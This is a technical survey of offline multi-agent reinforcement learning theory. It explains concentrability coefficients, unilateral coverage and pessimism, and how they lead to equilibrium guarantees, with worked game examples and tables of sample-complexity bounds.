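# Concentrability and distribution shift in offline multi-agent learning

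## What do density ratios measure when a policy is learned from fixed data?

Offline learning is the branch of reinforcement learning in which an algorithm must find a good policy, or way of acting, using only existing records of situations, the actions taken in them and the rewards that followed. Jiang and Xie (2025), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, give clinical trials, recommendation systems and online education as typical uses. The environment in these cases includes people, who are hard to simulate accurately, and an algorithm that experiments freely can do harm before it has learned much. In offline multi-agent learning, several decision-makers act at once, each one's reward depends on what all of them do, and the goal is an equilibrium among their policies rather than a single best policy.

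The main obstacle in both cases is distribution shift. The learner has to predict what would happen under a new policy from records of an old one, and the two policies produce situations and actions in different proportions. A density ratio measures this difference for a given outcome. It is the outcome's probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the data, so a ratio of 20 means that the outcome is twenty times as common under the new policy as in the records. The concentrability coefficient is the largest such ratio over all outcomes and all policies the learner has to evaluate. It appears as a multiplier in many error guarantees for offline learning.

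### The game and the data

Much of the recent theory for several players concerns the m-player contextual game, which has a single round. In *Fast Rates in α-Potential Games via Regularized Mirror Descent*, Chen and Zhang (2026) draw a context x from a distribution ρ, where x is whatever the players can observe before they act. Each of the m players then simultaneously picks an action from a finite set. Their combined choice, the joint action a = (a_1, …, a_m), gives player i a reward r_i(x, a) between 0 and 1. Actions don't affect the next context, so the players don't need to plan ahead.

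A policy π_i(a_i | x) gives the probabilities of player i's actions in each context x. A joint policy π(a | x) gives the probabilities of all players' combined actions. It is a product policy when the players randomise independently, so that π(a | x) = ∏_i π_i(a_i | x). We write π_−i for the policies of everyone except player i.

The dataset holds n independent records, each containing a context, a joint action and the players' possibly noisy rewards. The contexts and joint actions are drawn from a data distribution μ(x, a), which the learner does not know. The learner uses these records to estimate each player's reward function, usually by least squares over a class of candidate functions assumed to contain the true one. The regression error Z_i(x, a) is the difference between player i's estimated and true reward functions at context x and joint action a.

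In a game, the data must cover joint actions. Covering each player's actions separately is not enough, because μ need not be a product distribution. Suppose two drivers meet at a crossing with a traffic light, and the records show "first goes, second waits" half of the time and the reverse the other half. Each driver goes in half the records and waits in the other half, so each driver's own actions appear well covered. If the light is off and each driver tosses a coin instead, both go a quarter of the time. The records contain no such case, so the density ratio for that joint action is infinite.

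### The change-of-measure inequality

Least squares keeps the average squared error small under μ, because μ is where the records come from. The learner needs the error to be small under the policy it is going to use. One short inequality connects the two. Suppose that ρ(x)π(a | x) ≤ C·μ(x, a) for every context and joint action. Then

E_π[Z²] = Σ ρ(x)π(a | x)·Z(x, a)² ≤ Σ C·μ(x, a)·Z(x, a)² = C·E_μ[Z²].

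The expected squared error under π is at most C times the expected squared error under the data. The proof uses only the fact that squares are never negative, so replacing each weight with a larger one cannot shrink the sum. Chen and Jiang (2019), in *Information-Theoretic Considerations in Batch Reinforcement Learning*, use the square root of this bound, so the root-mean-square error under π is at most √C times that under the data. The earlier *Performance Bounds in Lp norm for Approximate Value Iteration* (Munos, 2007) covers any power p ≥ 1 with the factor C^(1/p), and also accounts for errors that spread between states through the environment's transitions.

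C is at least 1 because both distributions sum to one, so their ratio cannot be below 1 everywhere. The inequality cannot be tightened in general, because its two sides are equal when all the error is on the outcome with the largest ratio.

Suppose one player chooses between two actions in a single context, and the data contain action A 900 times and action B 100 times. Each observed reward is a fair coin flip, with variance 0.25. The average reward for A then has an expected squared error of 0.25/900, or about 0.00028, and the average for B has one of 0.25/100, or 0.0025. The mean of these two errors, weighted by how often each action appears in the data, is 0.9 × 0.00028 + 0.1 × 0.0025, or about 0.0005.

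| Policy to evaluate | Largest density ratio C | Actual squared error (×10⁻⁴) | Bound: C × 5.0 (×10⁻⁴) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same 90/10 mix as the data | 1 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Always A | 1.11 | 2.8 | 5.6 |
| Half A, half B | 5 | 13.9 | 25 |
| Always B | 10 | 25 | 50 |

The bound for "always B" is twice the true error, because half of the error under the data comes from A, which that policy never plays. The true error still grows with C, because a policy that always plays B can use only the 100 records of B, which is n/C = 1000/10. A concentrability coefficient is therefore best read as the factor by which the usable dataset shrinks. If B had never occurred, C would be infinite and no amount of data on A would help.

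The size of a ratio also depends on what one counts as an outcome. Jiang and Xie describe an environment with one state and two actions, where the data come from uniformly random play. A deterministic policy has a ratio of 2 at each step. If the outcome is the whole sequence of actions, the ratios multiply, reaching 2^20, or about a million, after 20 steps. Methods that reweight whole sequences have to use this larger ratio, but methods that estimate values state by state can avoid it because all the sequences pass through the same state.

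### Covering every policy or covering one good policy

Early work required the bound on the density ratio to hold for all policies. In *Error Bounds for Approximate Policy Iteration*, Munos (2003) sought to replace guarantees based on the worst error at any state, which regression does not control, with guarantees based on average squared error. An average requires a distribution, and the iterative algorithms in that literature produce a series of policies that nobody knows in advance, so the coefficient takes the worst case over all the policies the algorithm might produce. Chen and Jiang, who credit the original definition to that paper, require the ratio to stay below C for every state-action distribution that any policy can produce at any time step. The number of samples in their guarantee grows linearly with C.

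They also proved that some restriction of this kind is unavoidable, even for a learner that can choose its own data distribution. Their hard case is a tree of decisions in which one leaf gives slightly more reward than any other. With two actions and a depth of 20, the tree has about a million leaves. Any distribution puts a millionth of the data or less on at least one of them, so the coefficient is at least a million. A large C can therefore result from the environment as much as from the dataset.

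For a one-round problem, the all-policy coefficient is the largest value of ρ(x)/μ(x, a), so it depends on the rarest action. Uniformly random data give the smallest possible value, which is the number of actions. This is a strange standard if the rare actions are bad. *Provably Good Batch Reinforcement Learning Without Great Exploration* (2020) makes this objection using a two-armed bandit (a choice between two actions with unknown rewards) in which the data mostly contain the good arm. A good policy should be easy to find, but the all-policy condition still requires the data to cover policies that choose the bad arm.

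*Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning* (Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) uses the weaker requirement, single-policy concentrability, which bounds the density ratio for only one policy, normally the optimal one. The bound equals 1 when the data come from an expert who plays optimally.

The weaker condition is not enough for a naive learner that picks the action with the highest observed average. Suppose one action always pays 0.5, and ten others each pay 1 with probability 0.25 and otherwise nothing. The data contain the first action 990 times and each of the others once. With probability 1 − 0.75^10, or 94 per cent, at least one of the ten single trials paid 1, and the learner will then choose an action worth half as much as the best. Yet the single-policy coefficient is about 1.01, close to the ideal value of 1. More data does not remove the failure. Rashidinejad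 and colleagues proved that for any sample size of at least 500, there are problems with a coefficient of at most 1.1 in which this rule loses a constant amount.

Pessimism fixes this by subtracting from each action's average a penalty that shrinks as the number of observations grows. The learner then picks the action with the highest result. In their version, the penalty for an action seen N(a) times is b(a) = √(log(2K/δ)/(2N(a))), where K is the number of actions and δ is the tolerated probability of error. With K = 11 and δ = 0.001, the penalty is 0.07 for the action seen 990 times and 2.24 for an action seen once. The good action then scores 0.43, and an action whose only trial was lucky scores −1.24.

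The reason that covering one good policy now suffices takes one line. With high probability every true reward r(a) lies within b(a) of its observed average r̂(a). If â is the chosen action and a⋆ the best one, then

r(â) ≥ r̂(â) − b(â) ≥ r̂(a⋆) − b(a⋆) ≥ r(a⋆) − 2b(a⋆).

The middle step holds because the learner chose the action â with the highest penalised score. The loss is at most 2b(a⋆), which depends on coverage only through how often the data contain the best action. Since that action makes up at least a fraction 1/C of the data, the loss is at most of order √(C/n), up to a logarithmic factor. In the example, the explicit bound is 0.20, which is less than the 0.25 gap between the good action and the rest, so the learner must choose correctly. The all-policy coefficient of the same data is 1000, which gives a bound of 6.3 in the same formula. That bound is uninformative because rewards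 lie between 0 and 1, so the loss can never exceed 1.

On some datasets, another rule does better than pessimism. If the learner knows that the best action makes up more than half of the data, picking the most frequent action errs with a probability that falls exponentially in n. The case for pessimism is stronger with at least two contexts, where its error falls like 1/n when the data are nearly expert, and the rate slows smoothly to the usual 1/√n as coverage worsens. In the bandit case with C of 2 or more, no method can improve on √(C/n) by more than a logarithmic factor.

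The argument compares the chosen action with one fixed alternative, which a game does not have because what a player could gain depends on what the others do. Cui and Du (2022) proved in *When is Offline Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Game Solvable?* that data covering only the equilibrium are not enough, even with two players.

### Equilibria and the Nash gap

Write V_i(π) for player i's expected reward under the joint policy π. A unilateral deviation is a joint policy in which one player changes strategy and all the others keep theirs. A Nash equilibrium is a product policy from which no player can gain by a unilateral deviation. The Nash gap measures how far a product policy is from that state. It is the sum over players of what each could gain by deviating alone:

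Gap(π) = Σ_i [max over π_i′ of V_i(π_i′, π_−i) − V_i(π)].

The gap is zero exactly at a Nash equilibrium. Suppose each of the two drivers gets 1 for going alone, 0.5 for waiting and 0 for a collision. If both always go, each gets 0 and could get 0.5 by waiting, so the gap, summed over both drivers, is 1. If each tosses a fair coin, going and waiting both give 0.5 on average, so neither driver can gain by changing and the gap is 0.

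A coarse correlated equilibrium does not require players to choose their actions independently. The joint policy may be any distribution over joint actions, such as one coordinated by a shared signal, as long as no player gains by deciding to ignore the signal before seeing it. With the traffic light, for example, a driver who obeys it gets 0.75 on average, while one who decides in advance always to go, or always to wait, gets 0.5. Every Nash equilibrium is a coarse correlated equilibrium, but not the other way round.

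Coarse correlated equilibrium, the looser notion, is popular because it is easier to compute. Finding a Nash equilibrium of a general-sum game, where the players' interests may partly agree and partly conflict, is PPAD-complete, so nobody knows an efficient algorithm and few expect one. Simple repeated updates by each player lead to a coarse correlated equilibrium. Because of this difference, Chen and Zhang's *Pessimism-Free Offline Learning in General-Sum Games via KL Regularization* (2026) gives separate guarantees for the two notions.

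### The KL-regularised payoff

Pessimism in a game requires a measure of uncertainty for every joint action, which is expensive to build and awkward to tune. The alternative in both of these 2026 papers is to charge each player for moving away from a reference policy π^ref, a fixed and known product policy. The charge uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(a)·log(p(a)/q(a)),

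which is the average logarithm of the density ratio between p and q, with the average taken under p. It is zero when the two distributions agree and positive otherwise. Against a reference that plays A 90 per cent of the time and B 10 per cent, an even mix has a divergence of 0.51, "always A" has 0.11 and "always B" has 2.30, the logarithm of 10.

But KL divergence is an average, so it can be small even when one density ratio is large. If the reference plays B once in ten thousand times and a new policy plays it once in a hundred, the density ratio at B is 100, but the KL divergence is only 0.036. A small KL divergence therefore does not by itself give the C that the change-of-measure inequality needs. The bound on the ratio comes instead from the exponential form of optimal regularised policies.

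The regularised payoff of player i in context x is

V_i(x) = E[r_i(x, a)] − (1/η)·KL(π_i(· | x) ‖ π_i^ref(· | x)),

where the expectation is over joint actions from π. Replacing the plain reward by this payoff in the definitions above, and averaging over contexts, gives the regularised Nash equilibrium and the regularised Nash gap. A policy with a regularised gap of zero can still leave a player with something to gain in plain reward, if the gain is too small to cover the charge for moving.

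The regularisation penalty is the divergence from the reference divided by η, so a larger η means weaker regularisation. Moving from the 90/10 reference to an even mix incurs a penalty of 0.51 when η = 1 and 0.05 when η = 10. At η = 0.1 the penalty is 5.1, which exceeds any possible gain in reward when rewards lie in [0, 1], so the player stays close to the reference. When the penalty is instead written as β times the divergence, β = 1/η and a larger β means stronger regularisation.

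## Why is it not enough for the data to cover an equilibrium?

A learner can recognise an equilibrium only if it knows what each player would get by deviating from it, and records of equilibrium play contain no such deviations. Cui and Du used two small games to prove that these records are not enough.

In both zero-sum games, the row player receives the reward in the table and the column player receives its negative. There is a single context, and the rewards have no noise.

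| Game 1 | b₁ | b₂ |
|---|---|---|
| a₁ | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| a₂ | 0 | 0.75 |

| Game 2 | b₁ | b₂ |
|---|---|---|
| a₁ | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| a₂ | 1 | 0.75 |

The games differ only in the reward for (a₂, b₁). That joint action never appears in the dataset, and the other three each make up a third of it. In Game 1 the only equilibrium is (a₁, b₁). The row player would get 0 instead of 0.25 by switching to a₂, and the column player would pay 0.5 instead of 0.25 by switching to b₂. In Game 2 the only equilibrium is (a₂, b₂). The row player would get 0.5 instead of 0.75 by switching to a₁, and the column player would pay 1 instead of 0.75 by switching to b₁. The data cover both equilibria well, with a density ratio of 3. But the data look the same in both games, so the learner must give the same answer for both.

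Suppose that in this answer the row player chooses a₁ with probability p and the column player chooses b₁ with probability q. In a zero-sum game, the Nash gap is the most the row player could get against the column player's policy, minus the least the column player could pay against the row player's policy. In Game 1 the row player could get 0.5 − 0.25q by always playing a₁, and the column player could pay only 0.25p by always playing b₁. In Game 2 the row player could get 0.75 + 0.25q from a₂, and the column player could pay only 0.75 − 0.25p with b₂. Therefore

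Gap in Game 1 ≥ 0.5 − 0.25(p + q), and Gap in Game 2 ≥ 0.25(p + q).

The two bounds add up to 0.5, so the gap is at least 0.25 in at least one of the games, however many records there are. If the learner has both players toss a fair coin, the gap is exactly 0.25 in each game.

Pessimism, which solved the problem for a single decision-maker, does worse here than flipping coins. A pessimistic row player assumes the missing reward is 0 and plays a₁, while a pessimistic column player assumes it is 1 and plays b₂. The pair (a₁, b₂) has a gap of 0.5 in both games, because each player could gain 0.25 by switching.

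The general theorem applies to all games and datasets in which at most one deviation from the equilibrium is missing from the data and every other deviation has a density ratio of at most 2(A + B), where A and B are the players' numbers of actions. For any algorithm, the gap is at least 0.25 on some game in this class. Zhong, Xiong and colleagues (2022) independently found the same obstacle in *Pessimistic Minimax Value Iteration*, using a pair of three-action games and data on only two joint actions.

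### Covering every unilateral deviation

One of the games that Zhong and colleagues constructed also shows which data would have been enough. Suppose the learner knows five of the nine rewards, which form a cross:

| | b₁ | b₂ | b₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| a₁ | ? | −1 | ? |
| a₂ | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| a₃ | ? | −1 | ? |

(a₂, b₂) is an equilibrium whatever the four unknown rewards are, because a player who deviates alone loses 1 instead of 0.

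Unilateral concentrability is the condition that the data cover such a cross around some equilibrium. In the one-round game, the equilibrium-anchored coefficient is

C* = min over equilibria π* of max over i, π_i, x, a of ρ(x)·π_i(a_i | x)·π*_−i(a_−i | x) / μ(x, a).

C* is a maximum over every unilateral deviation from π*. We only need to check deviations that always play the same action in a given context, because every randomised deviation is a mixture of these. When the equilibrium is a single joint action in a single context, C* is one divided by the smallest data probability in the cross. The learner can run Cui and Du's algorithm without knowing C*, but Chen and Zhang object that nobody can check the condition without knowing the equilibrium.

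The crossing example shows that this condition is much stronger than covering an equilibrium. "First goes, second waits" and its reverse are both equilibria, and each makes up half of the traffic-light records. But if only one driver deviates from either equilibrium, the cars collide or both wait. The records contain neither outcome, so C* is infinite.

### Why this coverage is sufficient

Cui and Du also proved that a finite C* is enough in two-player zero-sum games. Their algorithm subtracts a penalty b(a) from each estimated reward r̂(a), solves the resulting game and keeps only the row player's policy. It then adds b(a) to r̂(a) instead, solves that game and keeps only the column player's policy. Adding the penalty is pessimistic for the column player, who tries to minimize the reward.

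A short argument for the one-round game explains where the deviations enter. Let V be the true expected reward, V_low the expected reward after subtracting the penalties, and (π_1^low, π_2^low) the equilibrium of the penalised game. Let V* be the reward at the true equilibrium (π_1*, π_2*). If every true reward lies within b(a) of its estimate, then

V* − min over π_2 of V(π_1^low, π_2) ≤ V(π_1*, π_2^low) − V_low(π_1*, π_2^low) ≤ 2·E[b(a)],

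where the expectation is over joint actions from (π_1*, π_2^low). The left side is what the row player loses by using the learned policy against the worst possible opponent. The equilibrium policy π_1* guarantees at least V* against anyone, including π_2^low. The learned policy guarantees at least its value in the penalised game, which is no lower than what π_1* would get there against π_2^low. The final step uses the fact that a penalised reward is at most 2b(a) below the true one.

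The penalties therefore matter under a pair that combines the row player's true equilibrium policy, π_1*, with an opponent policy, π_2^low, estimated from the noisy data. Since π_2^low depends on the data and can't be predicted in advance, the guarantee requires coverage of π_1* against every opponent policy. By the same argument for the column player, it also requires coverage of every row-player policy against π_2*.

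The full theorem concerns Markov games, which last H steps. At each step the players observe a state and act simultaneously, and their actions influence the next state. With S states and n recorded episodes, the gap is at most of order

√(C*·S·A·B·H³/n),

up to logarithmic factors, provided that n is at least C*·S·A·B·H⁴. The product AB appears because equilibrium policies may randomise, so the proof has to add up penalties over all joint actions. It disappears in games where the players take turns, which always have an equilibrium without randomisation. A single-agent problem is a game in which one player has only one action, so known single-agent lower bounds apply, and they show that the dependence on C*, S and H cannot be improved.

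### In what sense the condition is necessary

Cui and Du describe unilateral concentrability as the minimal assumption, meaning that it permits learning and no weaker assumption does. They note that a different minimal assumption, neither weaker nor stronger than theirs, could also exist. Their proof is a worst-case argument that there is a hard game for every algorithm, so learning may still be possible from some datasets with an infinite C*. Suppose the data contain only the row action a₁, and its reward is 1, the highest possible, against every column action. Then a₁ paired with any column action is an equilibrium, even though C* is infinite because the data contain no other row action. An assumption about rewards as well as coverage can therefore be weaker and still be enough for learning.

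The proof also uses unregularised rewards. Under the KL-regularised payoff, Hoeffding's lemma implies that a player can gain at most η/8 by leaving the reference policy while the opponent keeps to it. With η = 0.1, a learner that returns the reference policy without using any data has a regularised Nash gap of at most 0.025 in both Game 1 and Game 2. With η = 100 and a uniform reference policy, the KL terms can lower the gap by at most 0.014, so the counterexample still holds almost unchanged. *Beyond Pessimism* (2026), which studies KL-regularised zero-sum games, assumes unilateral coverage and cites Cui and Du to show that it is necessary, but that citation is convincing only when the regularisation is weak.

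The condition is still standard in work on unregularised games. For instance, *Pessimistic Minimax Learning for Public-Private Information Games under Unilateral Coverage* (2026) adapts the coefficient to games with private information and again takes the minimum over equilibria.

### Sharper bounds under the same condition

The factor AB in Cui and Du's bound is the number of joint actions. Yan, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Offline Zero-Sum Markov Games*, replaced it by A + B, the number of individual actions. Cui and Du reached the same scaling independently by attaching a bonus to each strategy. Yan and colleagues consider games without a fixed end, in which a reward t steps ahead counts γ^t as much as an immediate one, so 1/(1 − γ) plays the role of the number of steps. Their algorithm estimates the transition probabilities from the data, then repeatedly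 computes pessimistic values for each player in the estimated game. It finds a policy pair with a gap of order ε from about

C*_clipped·S·(A + B) / ((1 − γ)³ε²)

samples, for any target accuracy and without a minimum dataset size like the one in Cui and Du's theorem. They also proved a lower bound that matches this up to a logarithmic factor.

The clipped coefficient C*_clipped is defined like C*, but caps the probability in the numerator at 1/(S(A + B)). If a deviation always plays some joint action, the data need to contain that action only as often as if the deviation played it with the capped probability. C*_clipped can therefore be much smaller than C*, which is always at least max(A, B) because for each action there is a deviation that always plays it.

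Suppose a game has one state, two players with ten actions each, and an equilibrium in which neither player randomises. If the data are spread evenly over the 100 joint actions, C* is 100. The cap is 1/20, so C*_clipped is (1/20)/(1/100) = 5. Cui and Du have a separate theorem for data that cover every joint action, which depends only on the smallest data probability, here 1/100. The table leaves out constants, logarithms and factors for the length of the game.

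| Guarantee | Leading factor | Samples for a gap of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Cui and Du, unilateral coverage | C*·AB = 10,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Yan and colleagues, with C* in place of the clipped coefficient | C*·(A + B) = 2,000 | 200,000 |
| Yan and colleagues, clipped | 5 × 20 = 100 | 10,000 |
| Cui and Du, full coverage | 1/(smallest probability) = 100 | 10,000 |

Direct counting also gives 10,000 observations, since there are 100 joint actions and averaging 100 observations of each gives an error of about 0.1. The larger figures come from how the bounds account for errors, so a large C* does not by itself mean that the game is hard to learn.

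### Coverage of features instead of joint actions

Density ratios are computed separately for each joint action, without using any similarity between actions. Zhong and colleagues instead assume that rewards and transition probabilities are linear in a known vector of d features φ(s, a) of the state and joint action. The learner's uncertainty about a joint action is then √(φᵀΛ⁻¹φ), where Λ is the identity matrix plus the sum of φφᵀ over the recorded data. If each joint action has its own feature, this equals 1/√(1 + N), where N is the number of times the action appears in the data.

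Their "relative uncertainty" is the expected sum of these terms over the steps of the game, maximised over all unilateral deviations from an equilibrium and then minimised over equilibria. In the three-action game above, it equals 1/√(1 + n*), where n* is the count of the rarest joint action in the cross. If that action appears 99 times, the relative uncertainty is 0.1, whatever the counts outside the cross.

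Features help most when joint actions resemble each other. Suppose the learner in Cui and Du's example knows that the reward is the sum of a row-action term and a column-action term. The missing reward must then be 0.25 + 0.75 − 0.5 = 0.5, which rules out both Game 1 and Game 2. The remaining game's equilibrium is (a₂, b₁), the only joint action missing from the data. Its density ratio is infinite, but its features are a combination of those in the data.

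The Nash gap of their algorithm is at most 4β times the relative uncertainty, where β is proportional to d·H up to a logarithmic factor. They also proved that every algorithm has some game and dataset for which its expected gap is at least a constant times the relative uncertainty. The upper and lower bounds therefore differ by a factor of β, up to a constant. *Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback* (2026) extends relative uncertainty to learning from human feedback.

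### Ruling out bad deviations early

A learner may not need accurate estimates of a deviation that is clearly bad. Zhang, Bai and Jiang (2023), in *Offline Learning in Markov Games with General Function Approximation*, built a method on this idea that works for any number of players and for both Nash and coarse correlated equilibria. For every policy, the learner collects all the value functions in its class that fit the data acceptably well. The highest value among them is an optimistic evaluation of the policy, V^up, and the lowest is a pessimistic evaluation, V^low. The estimated gap of a candidate π is

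max over i and π_i′ of [V_i^up(π_i′, π_−i) − V_i^low(π)].

The estimate for each candidate compares the most a player might get by deviating with the least that player might get under the candidate. With high probability, it is at least as large as the true gap, defined as the largest gain any one player could make by deviating, not the sum of all players' gains. The learner chooses the candidate with the smallest estimate.

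The guarantee comparing the chosen policy with an equilibrium π* depends on the width of the interval between the two evaluations of π*. It also depends on one deviation per player, which we can choose to get the best bound. Choosing the deviation with the highest optimistic value adds only the width of that deviation's interval. If the data cover that deviation poorly, we can choose a better-covered one, but the bound then also includes the difference between their optimistic values. Unilateral concentrability instead depends on the worst-covered deviation, however bad it is for the player who makes it.

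Zhang and colleagues illustrate the saving with this game:

| Reward | b₁ | b₂ | b₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| a₁ | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| a₂ | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| a₃ | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |

The equilibrium is (a₁, b₁) if the row player maximises the reward (the paper's text reverses the roles). The data contain (a₁, b₁) with probability p₁ and each of the other four joint actions in the cross with a much smaller probability p₂. The remaining four cells share the rest of the probability equally. So C* is 1/p₂, and the unilateral bound requires about 1/(p₂ε²) samples to reach a gap of ε.

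But each of the four deviations lowers the payoff of the player who chooses it by 0.25. However small ε is, a learner can establish this from a fixed number of observations of each deviation, which takes about 1/p₂ samples. After that, the deviation with the highest optimistic value is (a₁, b₁) itself, which is common in the data, so the number of samples needed falls to about max{1/p₂, 1/(p₁ε²)}. With p₁ = 0.5, p₂ = 0.001 and ε = 0.01, the unilateral bound is 10 million samples and the new bound is 20,000, ignoring constants and logarithms.

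The saving depends on the size of the loss from deviating. If that loss were only 0.01 instead of 0.25, ruling out the deviation would take about 1/(p₂ × 0.01²) samples, and the advantage at ε = 0.01 would disappear. When an equilibrium policy randomises, all the actions it mixes are equally good, so no amount of data can rule any of them out. In Cui and Du's example, the missing deviation keeps its optimistic value of 1 for the row player however much data is collected. This method can't avoid that problem, because their theorem applies to every algorithm. The method also has to evaluate every candidate policy and every deviation, so the result shows how much data is enough but doesn't provide a fast algorithm.

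### Learning from demonstrations without rewards

In imitation learning, the data contain states and actions but no rewards, and the learner knows that the data come from experts playing a Nash equilibrium π^E. Behavioural cloning copies how often each expert chose each action in each state, and plays uniformly at random in states that never appear. In a one-round game, this works without any data on deviations. The players' actions cannot affect which states arise, so the learner only has to copy each player accurately in the states it has seen. It does not need the comparison that Cui and Du's learner could not make, because it already knows that the experts were at an equilibrium.

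With several steps, a deviating player can steer the game into states that the experts never visited. Freihaut, Viano and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Equilibria from Data*, measured this risk with a coefficient that compares states only. The finite-horizon version, for two players in a zero-sum game, is

C(π) = max over i, h, s and best responses π_i′ to π_−i of d_h(s; π_i′, π^E_−i) / d_h(s; π^E),

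where d_h(s; ·) is the probability of being in state s at step h. The deviating player chooses a best response to π_−i, but the opponent in the formula plays the expert policy.

Single-policy deviation concentrability is C(π^E), in which the deviating player responds optimally to the real experts. It equals 1 if each expert's policy is the only best response to the other's. All-policy deviation concentrability, C_max, is the largest value of C(π) over all policy pairs, so it also covers a player who responds optimally to a bad copy of an expert.

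Freihaut and colleagues proved that a finite C(π^E) is necessary in the worst case. For any algorithm that cannot ask the experts further questions, there is a game with an infinite C(π^E) in which the gap stays as large as the effective length of the game, 1/(1 − γ). This holds even with unlimited demonstrations and full knowledge of the transition probabilities. They left open whether a finite C(π^E) is also sufficient.

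Data that cover an equilibrium can omit states that matter when a player deviates. Freihaut, Cevher and colleagues (2025) give an example in *Rate optimal learning of equilibria from data*, using a three-state game. Player 2, who wants to keep the reward low, first chooses between a state where the reward is 0 and one where the players face a version of matching pennies. Matching pennies is worth 1 to player 1 under equilibrium play, so an expert player 2 always avoids it, and the demonstrations don't show how player 1 should play there. C(π^E) is finite because no best response to the expert leads to that state. But if the learned policy for player 1 plays matching pennies badly, going there becomes profitable for player 2.

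| Coefficients | What a fixed set of demonstrations permits |
|---|---|
| C(π^E) infinite | No general guarantee, even with known transitions |
| C(π^E) finite, C_max infinite | No general guarantee: for any algorithm, some game leaves a gap of at least (H − 1)/60 |
| C_max finite | Cloning reaches a gap of ε with about H⁴·S·A_max·C_max²/ε² samples |

Here A_max is the larger of the two players' action counts. In the worst case, any algorithm needs at least about C_max/ε² samples, so cloning's dependence on ε is optimal. Its dependence on C_max could still be improved from quadratic to linear.

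*Matching Multiple Experts* (2026) calls a bound consistent if zero imitation error guarantees an equilibrium. In the three-state game, zero error measured only on the states in the demonstrations does not guarantee one, because a copy can match the experts perfectly in every state they visited and still lose at matching pennies.

A learner that can query the experts avoids this problem. Freihaut and colleagues designed an algorithm that explores the game with one player following the expert policy while the other tries to reach every state, and queries the experts for their actions in the states it visits. The number of queries it needs is proportional to 1/ε² and doesn't depend on a concentrability coefficient. In a grid game with 72 states, the algorithm's gap shrank as the number of queries grew, while the gap of behavioural cloning stayed roughly constant regardless of the number of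 demonstrations.

Without such access, a developer would want to know C_max before relying on cloned policies, but C_max is difficult to calculate even for that grid. *Multi-agent imitation learning with function approximation* (2026) replaces C_max with a coefficient on expected features in games with linear structure. This coefficient is never larger than C_max, and it can be smaller when the features leave out details of the state that don't affect an action's value.

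## How does the coverage requirement grow with the number of players?

In most guarantees for offline games, the required number of samples is roughly the concentrability coefficient times a complexity factor, divided by the square of the target gap. The coefficient describes the data, and the complexity factor counts what the learner has to estimate. More players can increase either one. Better data lower only the coefficient, while a better algorithm or a stronger assumption about rewards can lower the complexity factor on the same data.

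The literature often conflates the coverage coefficient with the complexity factor. In their paper on general-sum games, Chen and Zhang credit the unilateral coverage assumption with making sample sizes grow with the sum of the players' action counts instead of their product. In their paper on fast rates, they instead credit the way Cui and Du build confidence intervals. The second account is accurate, because the sum enters through the complexity factor, and the coefficient multiplies that factor separately.

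### Joint coverage and unilateral coverage

Suppose ten players have five actions each in a single context. They have 5^10 = 9,765,625 joint actions, so covering every joint policy requires a coefficient of at least that number. Uniform data achieve this minimum.

Unilateral coverage of a product policy π requires much less. Its coefficient is

C(π) = max over i and a of π_−i(a_−i) / μ(a),

and the equilibrium-anchored coefficient C* is the smallest C(π) over all equilibria. If π is uniform play and the data are uniform too, nine opponents choose any given combination with probability 1/5^9, and each joint action has probability 1/5^10 in the data. The coefficient is 5. All of it comes from the deviating player, because the opponents act exactly as they do in the data.

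As with two players, no dataset can bring the coefficient below the size of the largest action set. Summing both sides of π_−i(a_−i) ≤ C(π)·μ(a) over all joint actions gives A_i ≤ C(π) for every player i, where A_i is the number of actions player i has. The left side sums to A_i because the opponents' probabilities sum to one for each of those actions.

A designer who knew π could also keep the coefficient at or below the sum of the action counts. For each record, the designer would pick one player with probability proportional to that player's number of actions, have that player act uniformly at random, and have the others follow π. The probability of a joint action in these data is Σ_i π_−i(a_−i) / Σ_j A_j, so no ratio exceeds Σ_j A_j, which is 50 in the example. If π is a single joint action, the best possible coefficient is 41, the number of joint actions in which at most one player deviates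 from π (π itself and four deviations for each of the ten players).

People who collect data usually don't know the equilibrium, and the coefficient can then be very large. If the data are uniform and each player's equilibrium policy gives its most likely action probability p, the ratio for each opponent is at most 5p. The ratios for the nine opponents multiply, so the coefficient is 5·(5p)^9.

| Probability p of each player's most likely action | Ratio per opponent | Unilateral coefficient |
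|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 1 | 5 |
| 0.22 | 1.1 | 12 |
| 0.30 | 1.5 | 192 |
| 0.40 | 2 | 2,560 |
| 1.00 | 5 | 9,765,625 |

Zhan, Fujimoto and colleagues (2025), in *Exploiting Structure in Offline Multi-Agent RL*, note that the unilateral coverage requirement can grow exponentially with the number of players in the worst case. *Sample-Efficient Distributionally Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Online Interaction* (2025), which studies players who guard against errors in their model of the environment, likewise finds that offline bounds again include the product of all players' action counts when the data are uniform. The table shows that this depends on the equilibrium, with the full product appearing when no player randomises and none of it when every player plays uniformly. The requirement also multiplies across players when regularised opponents move away from a reference policy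 that the data cover well.

### A bonus for each strategy

Cui and Du's first bound for two players contains AB, the product of the players' action counts. With more players, this term becomes the product of all the action counts. *Provably Efficient Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning via Strategy-wise Bonus* (Cui and Du, 2022) replaces the product with a sum by attaching one penalty to each joint policy instead of each joint action.

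Their motivating example, which doesn't involve a game, is estimating the average of M unknown quantities from n/M observations of each. Each estimate has an error of about √(M/n). If we lower each one by that amount to be safe, the average also falls by √(M/n). But the errors are independent and largely cancel, so the average of all n observations has an error of only about 1/√n.

The expected reward of a randomised policy is an average of this kind, taken over joint actions. In a one-round game where joint action a appears N(a) times, the two penalties are as follows, up to constants and logarithms:

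- for each joint action: Σ_a π(a) / √N(a)
- for each strategy: √(L · Σ_a π(a)² / N(a))

The square root of the second sum is, up to a constant, the standard deviation of the estimated reward of π. The factor L appears because the learner chooses its policy after seeing the data, so the error bound has to hold for all candidate policies at once. L is the logarithm of the number of policies needed to approximate every candidate closely. A product policy has only Σ_j A_j probabilities in each context, so L is about Σ_j A_j, up to a logarithm. A correlated joint policy has one probability for each joint action, so if the learner searched over all correlated policies, L would grow with the number of joint actions rather than with Σ_j A_j.

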